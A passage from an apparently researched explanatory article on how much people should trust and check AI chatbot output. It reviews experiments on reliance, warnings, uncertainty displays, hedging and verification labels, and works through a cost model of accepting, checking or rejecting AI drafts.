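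The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the first two experiments, a third group had an assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

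| Participants | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 97 students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The last two rows come from one experiment, in which Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random. The rows leave out 217 of its 420 participants, who received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. People's minds were also harder to change on the fifth question in this experiment. It was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which the participant had little confidence.

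When participants received feedback, they became much less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to their willingness to follow it, even when all four of its answers had been wrong.

In the second experiment, participants without feedback often rejected false claims. When an assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, the one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the one that was always right. But rejecting false claims did not make them more cautious later. They relied on both assistants equally, even though they said afterwards that the always-wrong one had made incorrect statements somewhat more often, rating it 4.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one.

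A fourth experiment, with 263 decision-makers recruited online, compared AI assistants with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. In the fifth conversation, AI assistants that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, while those that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively, which was not a significant difference. People seem to have relied more on past accuracy to judge a chatbot's next answer than to judge a person's.

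The first experiment is also a rare test of whether distrust improves discernment, because the assistant's answer to the fifth question was right for about half the participants. Jones and colleagues predicted that people would think harder about an unhelpful assistant's claims, giving true claims an advantage over false ones. Instead, true claims had a significantly smaller advantage in changing participants' confidence when they came from the unhelpful assistant than when they came from the one that had always been right (p = .042). True claims had a greater advantage when the assistant had been right half the time than when it had always been wrong (p = .023).

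This fits the distinction between suspicion and distrust. People have to judge each claim from an unpredictable source, but if a source has always been wrong and there are only two possible answers, they can just choose the other one. But each comparison involved only about 80 people, and true claims had no advantage overall, so the finding needs replicating.

Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Their experiments therefore measure reliance, not verification, but they still suggest where distrust comes from. Outside a laboratory, nobody reveals the correct answer after each conversation, and people often have to look it up themselves. Those who never check may therefore have little chance to learn that they should.

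### Habit, stakes and people who stop using chatbots

If the link between trust and checking is weak, that may be because people check out of habit. Pyae favours this view and compares verification to proofreading, which careful writers do whether or not they expect mistakes. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always checked the answer anyway. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who generally tended to reflect more on their work also reported more critical thinking. The all-or-nothing pattern in the browser logs looks like habit too, but the people who checked were also less trusting. A checking habit may begin with a bad experience and continue long after the person has stopped thinking about it.

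People may instead decide whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake and how hard checking is. Lee and colleagues found that 116 of their 319 participants gave possible bad consequences as a reason for critical thinking. One was a pharmacist who double-checked professional documents because an error could lead to suspension. Others skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial (55 people), because they had no time (44) or because they found the output hard to inspect (58), often for lack of knowledge. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 39% of respondents said that high stakes prompted them to double-check.

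Differences in stakes could hide an effect of distrust on checking. Suppose one person trusts a chatbot enough to use it for her tax return, and checks the result because a mistake would be expensive. Another distrusts it, uses it only to invent party games and checks nothing. The trusting person would appear more careful in a survey. Yet both might check more if they trusted the chatbot less and the task stayed the same. This may be why general trust predicted little about checking in Lee and colleagues' survey, where people chose their own tasks, but a lot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where everyone had the same tasks.

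Distrustful people may also stop using chatbots, and surveys of users would then miss them. Lee and colleagues, for example, surveyed only people who used generative AI at work every week. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Five had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and some of those five gave mistrust as a reason. The real share of non-users is probably higher, since people who reject chatbots are less likely to answer a survey about them.

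People who distrust a chatbot may give it up because having to check every answer means it saves them no time, so studies of its users would miss them. Their absence could bias the correlation between distrust and checking in either direction. The correlation will look too weak if the distrustful people who remain use the chatbot only for things that need no checking, and too strong if they are the ones who don't mind checking.

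A correlation near zero is compatible with any of these explanations or a mixture of them, so it cannot show which is right. It also cannot show whether trust affects checking or checking affects trust. Someone who often checks a reliable chatbot may keep finding that its answers are right and come to trust it, while someone who often checks a poor one will come to distrust it. In a survey that includes both, frequent checkers may be no more or less trusting than anyone else, even though checking has strongly affected how much each of them trusts their chatbot.

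### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out whether distrust causes checking, researchers would have to change people's trust and keep everything else the same. Yazan and colleagues' procedure would need only a few additions. Before the first question, researchers could randomly assign participants to see evidence that the chatbot is often wrong or evidence that it is usually right. Both groups would then get the same answers to the same questions. The researchers would measure trust before the task as well as after it, and log every source participants opened.

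Researchers could also randomly vary the bonus for a correct answer and the effort needed to check it, for example by putting a reliable source one click away for some participants. If stakes and effort matter most, these changes will affect checking more than the evidence about the chatbot does. If checking is mainly a habit, neither these changes nor the evidence will have much effect, and people's checking before the experiment will best predict their checking during it.

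A single session cannot show whether people give up on a chatbot they distrust. To find out, researchers would need to give participants access to the chatbot for several weeks and let them do their tasks without it if they chose. They would also have to keep collecting data from participants who stopped using it, and include them when comparing the groups. Comparing only those who kept using it would bring back the selection problem that affects the surveys.

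## How much checking does a given degree of distrust justify?

Checking takes time and often finds nothing wrong, so a reader can sensibly skip it if she trusts the source a great deal, or if she trusts it so little that she can throw the work away unread. A simple model of expected losses shows when checking is worthwhile between these extremes.

Suppose the reviewer receives a section of her report that an AI system drafted. She can accept it, check it, or reject it unread and write the section herself. Let p be the chance that the draft is flawed, which stands for her degree of distrust. L is the loss from using a flawed draft, G is the loss from discarding a sound one, and k is the cost of a check. A check catches a flaw with probability d and wrongly rejects a sound draft with probability f. (In signal detection terms, d is the hit rate of the check, not d', and f is its false-alarm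 rate.) Her expected losses are:

Accept: pL

Check: p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fG + k

Reject: (1 − p)G

If she checks, she always loses k, plus L if she misses a flaw and G if she rejects a sound draft. If she rejects the draft unread, she loses G only if it was sound, because she would have had to replace a flawed draft anyway.

In an invented example, correcting an error after publication takes 200 minutes, rewriting a sound section takes 30, and a check takes 10. The check catches 70% of flawed drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones.

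| Chance that the draft is flawed | Accept | Check | Reject unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 15.9 | 28.5 |
| 15% | 30.0 | 21.6 | 25.5 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 30.1 | 21.0 |

Accepting and checking are equally good when p = (k + fG) / (dL + fG), which is 13/143, or about 9%. Checking and rejecting are equally good when p = [(1 − f)G − k] / [(1 − d)L + (1 − f)G], which is 17/87, or about 19.5%. She should accept if p is below about 9%, check if it is between about 9% and 19.5%, and reject if it is higher.

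Strong distrust can therefore make it rational to stop checking. People with middling trust would then check most, so a survey could find no overall link between trust and checking even if everyone in it behaved sensibly.

### Better and worse checks

The range in which checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the quality of the check, the resources it takes, and what is at stake. In each row of the next table, only the listed values change.

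| Situation | Checking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| Original values | 9.1% and 19.5% |
| The check catches only 50% of flaws | 12.6% and 13.4% |
| The check wrongly rejects 30% of sound drafts | 12.8% and 13.6% |
| The check takes 2 minutes | 3.5% and 28.7% |
| Replacing a sound draft takes 200 minutes | 18.8% and 70.8% |
| A published error costs 2,000 minutes | 0.9% and 2.7% |
| A published error costs 2,000 minutes, and the check catches 99% of flaws | 0.7% and 36.2% |

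A weak check is rarely worth making. If a check catches fewer than about 48% of flaws, or wrongly rejects more than about 32% of sound drafts, the reviewer should accept or reject without it, however much she trusts the source. This matters for the programmers who looked longer at AI-labelled code without any specific check to do, because looking longer takes more time (k) and may not catch more flaws (d).

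When an error does ten times as much harm, the reviewer should start checking at a much lower level of distrust. She should also stop using the source at a much lower level of distrust, because a check that misses 30% of flaws leaves too much risk. To use a moderately unreliable source for important work, she needs a better check, such as looking up every figure.

An overseer who would need 200 minutes to write the section herself cannot easily replace a draft, so checking is her best choice even when most drafts are flawed.

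The biased check in the third row raises more false alarms without catching more flaws, so it is less discerning than the original. Distrust might instead make the reviewer stricter without changing her discernment. With the original d' of 1.81, she could catch 90% of flaws at a false-alarm rate of 30%. Checking would then be best when p was between about 10% and 27%, and the stricter check would do better than the original whenever p was above 13%.

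The model also leaves out what a check reveals about the source, which she can use when later drafts arrive. Suppose she believes that 25% of drafts are flawed and so rejects them all. Checking one would take her about 5 minutes more on average than rejecting it. If the true figure has fallen to 2%, discovering this would save her about 25 minutes on every later draft. Occasional checks are therefore worthwhile well outside the range in the table, and without them she cannot find out that her distrust is out of date.

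### Combining the source with the content

The reviewer has to estimate p from what she knows about the source and what she sees in the draft. Bayesian accounts treat beliefs as probabilities and use both kinds of evidence to revise them. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compare two such accounts in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

In the first, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and in effect flips a coin. Suppose the reviewer thinks a source is 60% likely to be reliable, and it then makes a claim that she considered only 10% likely.

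She could have received this report in two ways. The source may be reliable and the claim true, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. Or the source may be unreliable and the coin favoured the claim, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. The total is 0.26, so the chance that the source is reliable falls from 60% to 0.06 / 0.26, or 23%. The claim is true in all of the first case and a tenth of the second, a total of 0.08, so its probability rises from 10% to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%.

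The reviewer should therefore trust the source less than before but believe the claim more. If she had first considered the claim 90% likely, her confidence in the source would have risen to 73% and her belief in the claim to 97%. In this model, her trust in the source rises whenever she already thought the claim more than 50% likely, and falls whenever she thought it less than 50% likely.

In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a source's reliability runs from always right, through random, to always wrong. They call the far end anti-reliability, and a claim from an anti-reliable source is evidence for its opposite. In a conference paper with the same title as the later article, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) give the example of a traveller who should go right when a systematic liar says to go left.

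A source that is usually wrong is useful to a listener only if she knows what the opposite of its answer is, as with the two-answer questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But a reviewer who knows that a figure of 4.2 million is false has learned almost nothing about the true figure.

### Do people reason this way?

In four experiments, Collins and colleagues tested whether people both raise and lower their belief in a claim depending on its source. In one, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. For example, the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. When they repeated this with 79 people from an online work platform, reliable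 sources raised the ratings by 2.23 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73.

The other two experiments reversed the order, so that people rated the source before and after learning what it had claimed. Expected claims raised its perceived reliability by about half a point in both experiments. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points among 131 people in the first of these and by 0.2 points among 79 people in the second. The second result was too uncertain to confirm or rule out an effect.

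Collins and colleagues interpret the loss of belief in claims from unreliable sources as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, taking their word as evidence for the opposite. A simpler explanation is that people may have given the claim some credit when they first saw it without a source, because they assumed an ordinary, sensible person had made it, and then withdrawn that credit on learning that the speaker was a drug addict. The mixture of sources in the 2015 paper makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. It includes a used car salesperson, who might well mislead a buyer, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, whose readings should be random.

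### When the same doubt counts twice

On the Bayesian view, a source's record is evidence about its next claim, so an appeal to the speaker's character is often not a fallacy, though traditional textbooks on argument treat it as one. The reviewer can reasonably start with a higher p for a system that has made many mistakes. But she risks counting that record twice if she uses it again when she interprets what she reads.

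Suppose she starts with a p of 15%. In the past, 60% of flawed drafts have looked odd to her, and so have 20% of sound ones. If a draft looks odd, she should multiply the odds that it is flawed by 60/20, or 3, which raises p to 35%. If it looks normal, she should multiply them by 40/80, or 0.5, which lowers p to 8%. With the original costs, she should reject a draft that looks odd and accept one that looks normal.

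Now suppose a draft seems odd to her only because she knows an AI wrote it. Her starting figure of 15% already accounts for the AI's record. If she treats her reaction as new evidence, she arrives at 35% instead of 8% and throws away a draft she should have used. The game developer who read strange code more charitably when a person had written it runs this risk.

Two facts about the source can also overlap as reasons for doubt. If the manager has told the reviewer that an AI wrote the draft, its AI-like style is no further reason for doubt, unless AI drafts in that style tend to contain more errors than other AI drafts.

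In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the surprising claim lowered the chance that the source was reliable to 23%. Using that figure to judge the same claim again would be a subtler mistake, because the claim's implausibility has already lowered trust in the source and would now count against the claim a second time. The claim would get a probability of 15%, when the correct answer is 31%. The 23% can be used to judge the source's next claim.

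A reviewer who updates her trust correctly can still entrench a mistake. If she is wrong about a subject, accurate statements will surprise her, and she will come to distrust the source that makes them. Collins and colleagues report that in computer simulations based on Olsson and Angere's model, groups of agents typically drift into opposing camps. Verification can correct the mistake, because the system's record hardly matters to whether a figure is right once the reviewer has found that figure in the original statistical table.

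### How people monitor machines

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in Automation*, studied people operating a simulated industrial plant with automatic controls. The less the operators trusted the automation, the more they monitored it. When they distrusted it, they tended to switch it off and do the job by hand. This resembles the sequence in the model, with manual control in place of rejection.

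Operators were less sensible about what counted as a reason for distrust. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's performance. Their distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, though not to separate components. Some spreading is reasonable if the functions can fail for the same reason. A reviewer who finds an invented citation in an AI draft has good reason to suspect the other citations, but less reason to suspect the grammar.

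Later research concentrated on the opposite problem, too little checking. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed evidence that people often don't monitor a machine closely enough when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices did this, and simple practice did not stop it. A reliable system encourages the habit because checks rarely find an error.

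But missing a fault does not prove that someone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers need to know how often an ideal operator would have looked, since even that operator would sometimes be looking elsewhere. In the accept-check-reject model, if 2% of drafts are flawed and the original costs apply, the reviewer should accept drafts unchecked, apart from occasional checks to see whether the source has changed. About one in fifty of the drafts she publishes will then be flawed, and her manager may call her complacent after each flawed one. She would be complacent, though, if the share of flawed drafts had risen to 12% and she had not checked often enough to notice.

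Yazan and colleagues' browser logs show that less trusting chatbot users checked more, as Muir and Moray also found in their study. But a plant operator can usually check by glancing at an instrument. For someone reading a chatbot's answer, k may be several minutes of searching, so findings about quick monitoring do not transfer directly.

### The right level of distrust differs by model

A general attitude to "AI" is a poor basis for estimating p because AI models differ greatly in what they do when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions that a model can answer or decline, on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, gives a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The company reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's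 Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Each percentage is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and declined or only partly answered the rest.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Combining it with the other results gives a rough estimate of how often each model's answers are wrong. The last column leaves out partial answers.

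| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 22% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but it answered most of the other questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 59% correctly but left far more unanswered. If the reviewer's costs were the original ones and her drafts were as error-prone as these answers, she should accept Gemini 4 Carbon's work and reject the other two models' work without reading it.

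She shouldn't apply the figures so literally, because the questions are hard by design. When the company revised the test in October, it removed the ones that had become too easy. Errors in routine work are probably much rarer. But a draft contains many claims, and if 20 claims each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is. It may then make sense to check the few claims that matter most and accept the rest.

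How much checking is justified also depends on the subject. When the test was new, the leading models in its six fields came from three companies, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page recommends choosing a model for its intended use rather than its general performance. A reviewer might reasonably accept a model's account of a programming language but check its account of a court ruling.

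Hallucination rates can differ much more between tests than between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. For someone deciding whether to check a draft, p cannot be both 51% and 2%, and perhaps neither is close to it.

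The reviewer can get a better estimate by thoroughly checking a random sample of drafts from her own work. If 10% of all the drafts were flawed, a check that caught every flaw would have just under a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 29. If her check misses 30% of flaws, she needs 42 drafts to be equally sure, and she has to recheck any she flags in case of a false alarm. At 10 minutes each, the 42 drafts would take seven hours, and she would have to start again when the provider replaced the model.

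## Which ways of prompting doubt improve oversight?

Most chatbot users get only a one-line notice that the system can make mistakes, and the notice applies equally to every answer. To help with oversight, it should lead people to reject more of the flawed output without rejecting more of the sound output, but few experiments measure both effects.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish cues within the answer, such as a cited source or a hedge, from information about which kinds of content tend to be wrong. In their review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, though they are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt.

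### General warnings

One of the earliest experiments had the most favourable result. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. In one answer, "white" became a pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the blatant one. Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows how accurate participants thought the answers were, from 1 to 5.

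| Answers | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the fabricated answers and left belief in the genuine ones unchanged. Participants identified 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate with the warning and 25% without it. For the blatant ones, the figures were 57% and 48%. But the warning did not make people less likely to "like" or share fabricated answers.

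The experiment probably overstates how much the warning would help in ordinary use. Two-thirds of the answers contained fabrications, so doubt was justified more often than usual. Participants also only had to judge the answers, whereas people who consult a chatbot are usually trying to get something else done.

Later tests were less encouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three invented patients, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that always contradicted their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a warning and 15.3% without one. The estimate is imprecise, and students followed the advice so rarely that the warning had little room to reduce reliance. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both possible diagnoses, so the experiment could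 not show whether a warning helps students reject bad advice.

In the first experiment of *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT arguing that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, placed after the article, changed neither their trust in AI nor their agreement with the article's claims. A longer passage before the article, explaining why AI systems produce biased and invented information, lowered trust in AI but did not significantly change agreement with the claims.

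The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. The passage again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement fell just short of significance (p = .071). Some people saw a correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. The correction reduced agreement (p = .008), though not significantly more than the passage did. People who got both the passage and the correction agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never read the article.

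Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who were only told to distrust AI did not know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied some of that knowledge but also gave readers the conclusion, so it replaced their checking instead of prompting it. Neither experiment included an accurate article on the same subject, so it is unknown whether the passage would also have made people doubt sound arguments.

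In an experiment summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the advice.

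### Saying where a system fails

A more specific warning might tell people which of the system's answers to doubt. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who identified fake hotel reviews, landscape types in satellite images, or bird species. On each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with descriptions of where the AI did badly.

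The researchers simulated the AI and told participants that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one problem group and one of five in another. One problem group consisted of two similar species of woodpecker. For items from a problem group, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions improved the detection of errors across all three tasks, but the original results are weaker. People with descriptions were more accurate than people working without the AI on hotel reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. The descriptions showed a clear benefit for only one of the six problem groups, the woodpeckers. Seeing the AI's answers alone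 made people less accurate on that group than working unaided, and the descriptions prevented this drop.

The hotel reviews show why knowing where a system fails may not be enough. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right about only 20% of a certain kind, participants could have scored 80% on that kind by always contradicting it. But participants given the description did not do significantly better than those without it. Cabrera and colleagues think the participants did not know whether to override the AI. With the woodpeckers, a doubtful participant could look at the picture again and see which bird it was.

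The descriptions also had no visible downside. People who saw them did at least as well on ordinary items as people working alone, and trusted the AI as much as people who saw no descriptions. The groups were small, but these results make descriptions more promising than a warning that lowers trust in everything.

General training about AI may not protect people from plausible errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those offered flawed ChatGPT suggestions did significantly worse at diagnosing invented cases than those offered error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

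### Showing how uncertain the model is

An AI system can also indicate which of its answers, or which parts of them, are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three ways of doing this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. A language model's answers were right for four of the questions and wrong for the other four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and another saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A third saw a diagram of how the supporting and opposing arguments related to the main claim, with a score for each. A fourth group saw no indication of uncertainty.

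The table gives the share of answers that participants rejected. The values of d' are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 17% | 0.90 |
| The whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.60 |
| Single words | 43% | 11% | 1.02 |
| Relations between claims | 48% | 18% | 0.87 |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. Highlighting single words made people agree with the model more often, although one would expect a display of uncertainty to make them agree less. People may have assumed that the words without highlighting were reliable.

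According to the logs, participants without any display clicked on a link for 56% of the questions and searched the web for 34%. With the diagram, these figures fell to 32% and 25%. The researchers regard this as a shift from independent checking to reliance on the model's own cues.

But people with the diagram also checked more selectively. They searched the web for 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. For people with no display, the two rates did not differ significantly. The diagram therefore seems to have mainly prevented unnecessary searches, and people who saw it rejected about as many wrong answers as people who searched more. Catching about as many errors with less checking is an improvement for a busy overseer, although this experiment found no saving in time.

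More selective searching did not lead to better answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that search engines could not easily answer. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The uncertainty scores were also imperfect because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of current methods. If a model is confidently wrong, showing its uncertainty scores will direct people away from the error.

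The displays lowered people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.25 out of 5 without a display to 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with the diagram. Their confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly. This could be a problem for oversight, because an overseer who doubts her own judgement may find it harder to overrule the system.

### Hedging and the model's tone

Users are almost certain to notice an answer that begins "I'm not sure", whereas they may never open a diagram. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up, depending on how the model introduced it. People relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which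 suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

Hedging can also make people's final answers more accurate. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers to medical questions, and answered more questions correctly, when the model hedged in the first person. Impersonal hedges, such as saying that there is some uncertainty, were less effective. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to designers based on this study, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with actual users.

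Hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and people rely on 4% of its hedged answers and 96% of the others. If it hedges on 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, people will reject 73% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones. If it instead hedges on 23 answers at random, they will reject about 25% of both. People respond to hedges the same way in both cases, but the random hedges don't help them tell wrong answers from right ones.

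Researchers can make a model's hedges match its errors more closely. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, but became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the model's wording matched its internal confidence.

An explanation can have the opposite effect to a hedge. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also described in the review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

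A chatbot's politeness may affect how carefully people check its answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave students 30 difficult four-option quiz questions. A simulated chatbot, which was wrong on nine questions, helped 120 of the students. It used a neutral tone with 68 of them and polite phrases such as "with respect" with the other 52. After each question, all students learned whether they had answered correctly.

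Pak and colleagues count accepting a right answer as a hit, the reverse of the definition used here. Their measure of discernment, A′, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. Students scored 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, a tiny but statistically significant improvement. Their measure of bias rose from 0.10 to 0.20, meaning students were more cautious about accepting the polite chatbot's answers.

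The true improvement may be larger, because the published rates do not fit the quiz scores. In the polite group, the hit rate was 62% and the false-alarm rate 20%. If these were shares of the 21 right answers and the nine wrong ones, students could have scored at most about 68%, but they scored 69%. The rates make sense as shares of all 30 questions. On that reading, students rejected about 33% of the polite chatbot's wrong answers and 11% of its right ones, compared with 17% and 9% for the neutral chatbot. As defined here, d' would then be about 0.8 with the polite chatbot and 0.4 with the neutral one, although students still accepted most of the wrong answers.

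Students did not trust the polite chatbot significantly less, but they found the quiz more mentally demanding with it. As in the experiment on free tuition, something unexpected may have made people read more closely without making them distrust the source. But the researchers had used AI to rewrite the answers, which changed their content as well as their tone. In one published example, a false account of who designed a Californian mansion, the polite version ended by saying that the architect's role deserved further inquiry, which a student could easily take as a hint to doubt the answer.

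Other experiments also suggest that a chatbot's manner affects how much people rely on it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes studies in which people liked humanlike AI agents more but followed robotic ones more. In these experiments, users could not tell from an agent's manner whether a given answer was right. However, Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026) reports Oxford research in which models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes. Making a chatbot friendlier might therefore give users more errors to catch, even if they relied on it less.

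### Labels that say a person has checked

An organisation can also have someone check AI output before release and tell users that it was checked. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university that gave 85 students AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A teaching assistant compared everything with the course documents and corrected it before release. The materials were labelled "AI-generated and academically verified", and the verification note gave her name.

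Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggest that the label affected people differently. One student said she had been half-listening for a mistake until she learned the material was verified, then relaxed and learned from it. Another said the label made him more critical, because he could stop asking whether the material was right and ask deeper questions instead. Several trusted the teaching assistant because they knew her, so a label with a stranger's name, or no name, might reassure people less.

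It may be reasonable for students to relax after seeing such a label. The assistant needed about 30 minutes to check each week's materials, or roughly 1.8 minutes per student over five weeks, and she knew the subject better than they did. It would be wasteful for 85 students to repeat her work. Exam results were better than expected for the half of the course with the new materials, but the study had no group that received the same materials unchecked, so it cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of having extra materials. Dang and Nguyen also did not test whether students noticed errors that the assistant had missed.

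The risk is that the label stays the same when the checking gets worse. Suppose 15 of every 100 items contain an error. A careful checker who corrects 12 of them leaves 3% of the items flawed, while a hurried one who corrects three leaves 12%. In the earlier example of the agency report, checking becomes worthwhile when about 9% of items are flawed. By that threshold, a reader should accept the first checker's items and check the second's, but she can't tell from the label which checker she has.

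Dang and Nguyen expect this risk to grow as universities produce more material, because AI makes it almost free to generate, but checking it still takes staff time. A new version of the model could also make mistakes that checkers haven't learned to look for. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. The record would be more useful if it also included the number of errors found, and if a second person rechecked a random sample to estimate how many were missed.

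### Do AI evaluators avoid source bias?

If people judge a text differently depending on who wrote it, an organisation might have an AI model check it instead. In the experiment on fallacies in news comments, the AI models' ratings did not change significantly with the label. Ratings were much less stable in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four language models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, and the stated author was varied. Without a stated author, the models' ratings were largely similar. When the statements supposedly came from a Chinese person, all four models gave lower agreement ratings.

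The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different kinds of judgment. A model can work out from the text alone whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so it has little use for the author's identity. How far to agree with a political statement has no fixed answer, so associations with the author have more room to affect the rating. The labels also differed in how much they revealed about the writer's likely politics. A nationality may suggest a government's position, while the label "human" or "AI" suggests little. The experiments also used different models, so some of the difference in results could be due to how developers trained them.

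An AI evaluator may be unaffected by the source when it checks an argument but biased when it judges the same author's political claims. An organisation can test for this by giving the evaluator the same text under different authors' names. This is harder with a human reviewer, who would remember the first reading. If the scores change, the organisation can hide the author's name from the evaluator. This also hides the author's past accuracy, which is useful information, but the organisation can still use it to decide which texts to check most thoroughly.
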